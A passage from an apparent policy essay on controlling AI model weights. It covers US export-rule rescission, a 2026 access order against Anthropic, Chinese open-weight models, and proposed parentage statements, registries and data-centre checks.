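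Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the export category for weights no longer exists.

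The department can still act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not restrict access by citizenship, so it switched both off worldwide until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order had a sound legal basis, because users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic still controlled access to the models. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

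### Suppliers outside the rule, receivers without laboratories

Like the grain treaty, a rule for weights would probably leave out some of the largest suppliers. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. By 2026, they had roughly 61 percent of the usage among OpenRouter's top models, according to Lawfare. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3, for anyone to download (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). An American or European rule that bound only domestic developers would not cover that release.

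The Parties to the Protocol exempted trade with non-Parties from the detailed statement, so each importing country had to demand the list on its own. The draft avoids that mistake by applying to hosting sites, wherever a model's developer is based. A site that wanted users in the country would need a statement for every model it hosted, including Kimi K3. The site's owners might block those users instead, and a government that relied on Chinese models might then waive the requirement, just as a country short of food might accept a shipment with inadequate documents.

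The United States and China, the two biggest producers of AI models, seem unlikely to adopt such a rule soon. Washington had imposed no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences and procurement bans instead. That month, China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, to its export control list, according to *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (The News International, 2026). Both governments are concerned with who gets a model, and neither country's measures would let a recipient know what the model was made from.

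Many recipients couldn't find out for themselves what they had received. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* acknowledges "the limited capabilities of many countries" to deal with the risks of modified organisms. A hospital or small ministry that downloads a model is in a similar position. Such users would gain the most from a "contains" statement with a hash, which they could check with one command.

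An international version of the rule would have to be part of a treaty. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a framework convention on AI with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already agree. A parentage statement is specific enough to be one of those obligations, but there is little sign yet that states agree on one.

### Registries, hosting sites and cloud providers

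The draft would also need a public database, like the Biosafety Clearing-House, where a user could look up a hash and find the publisher. China's filing numbers for public AI apps are a partial example, since they identify a registered model but not the models it was built from. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and plans to measure how often its checks block legitimate submissions. Whoever runs a registry of weights should measure this too before any government makes registration compulsory, because honest uploaders who find the form too slow will fill it in badly or go elsewhere.

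Hosting sites have no common standard to build on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no widely adopted framework for deciding when developers should release advanced weights. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring models afterwards is difficult.

Cloud providers have come closer to having real duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites proposals to make them identify their customers, as banks do. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the US rule of January 2025 advised providers that helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. That guidance no longer had a purpose once the export category for weights was removed.

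The rule of November 2026 requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the combined rating of 2,500 chips that each just meet the bureau's main performance test for advanced chips. These checks cover the customer and the amount of computing power, so a data centre can pass them without knowing whose weights are on its machines. The model in the fraud case needed only one server. To identify who sent it, the investigator would depend on whatever billing records the server's owner had kept.
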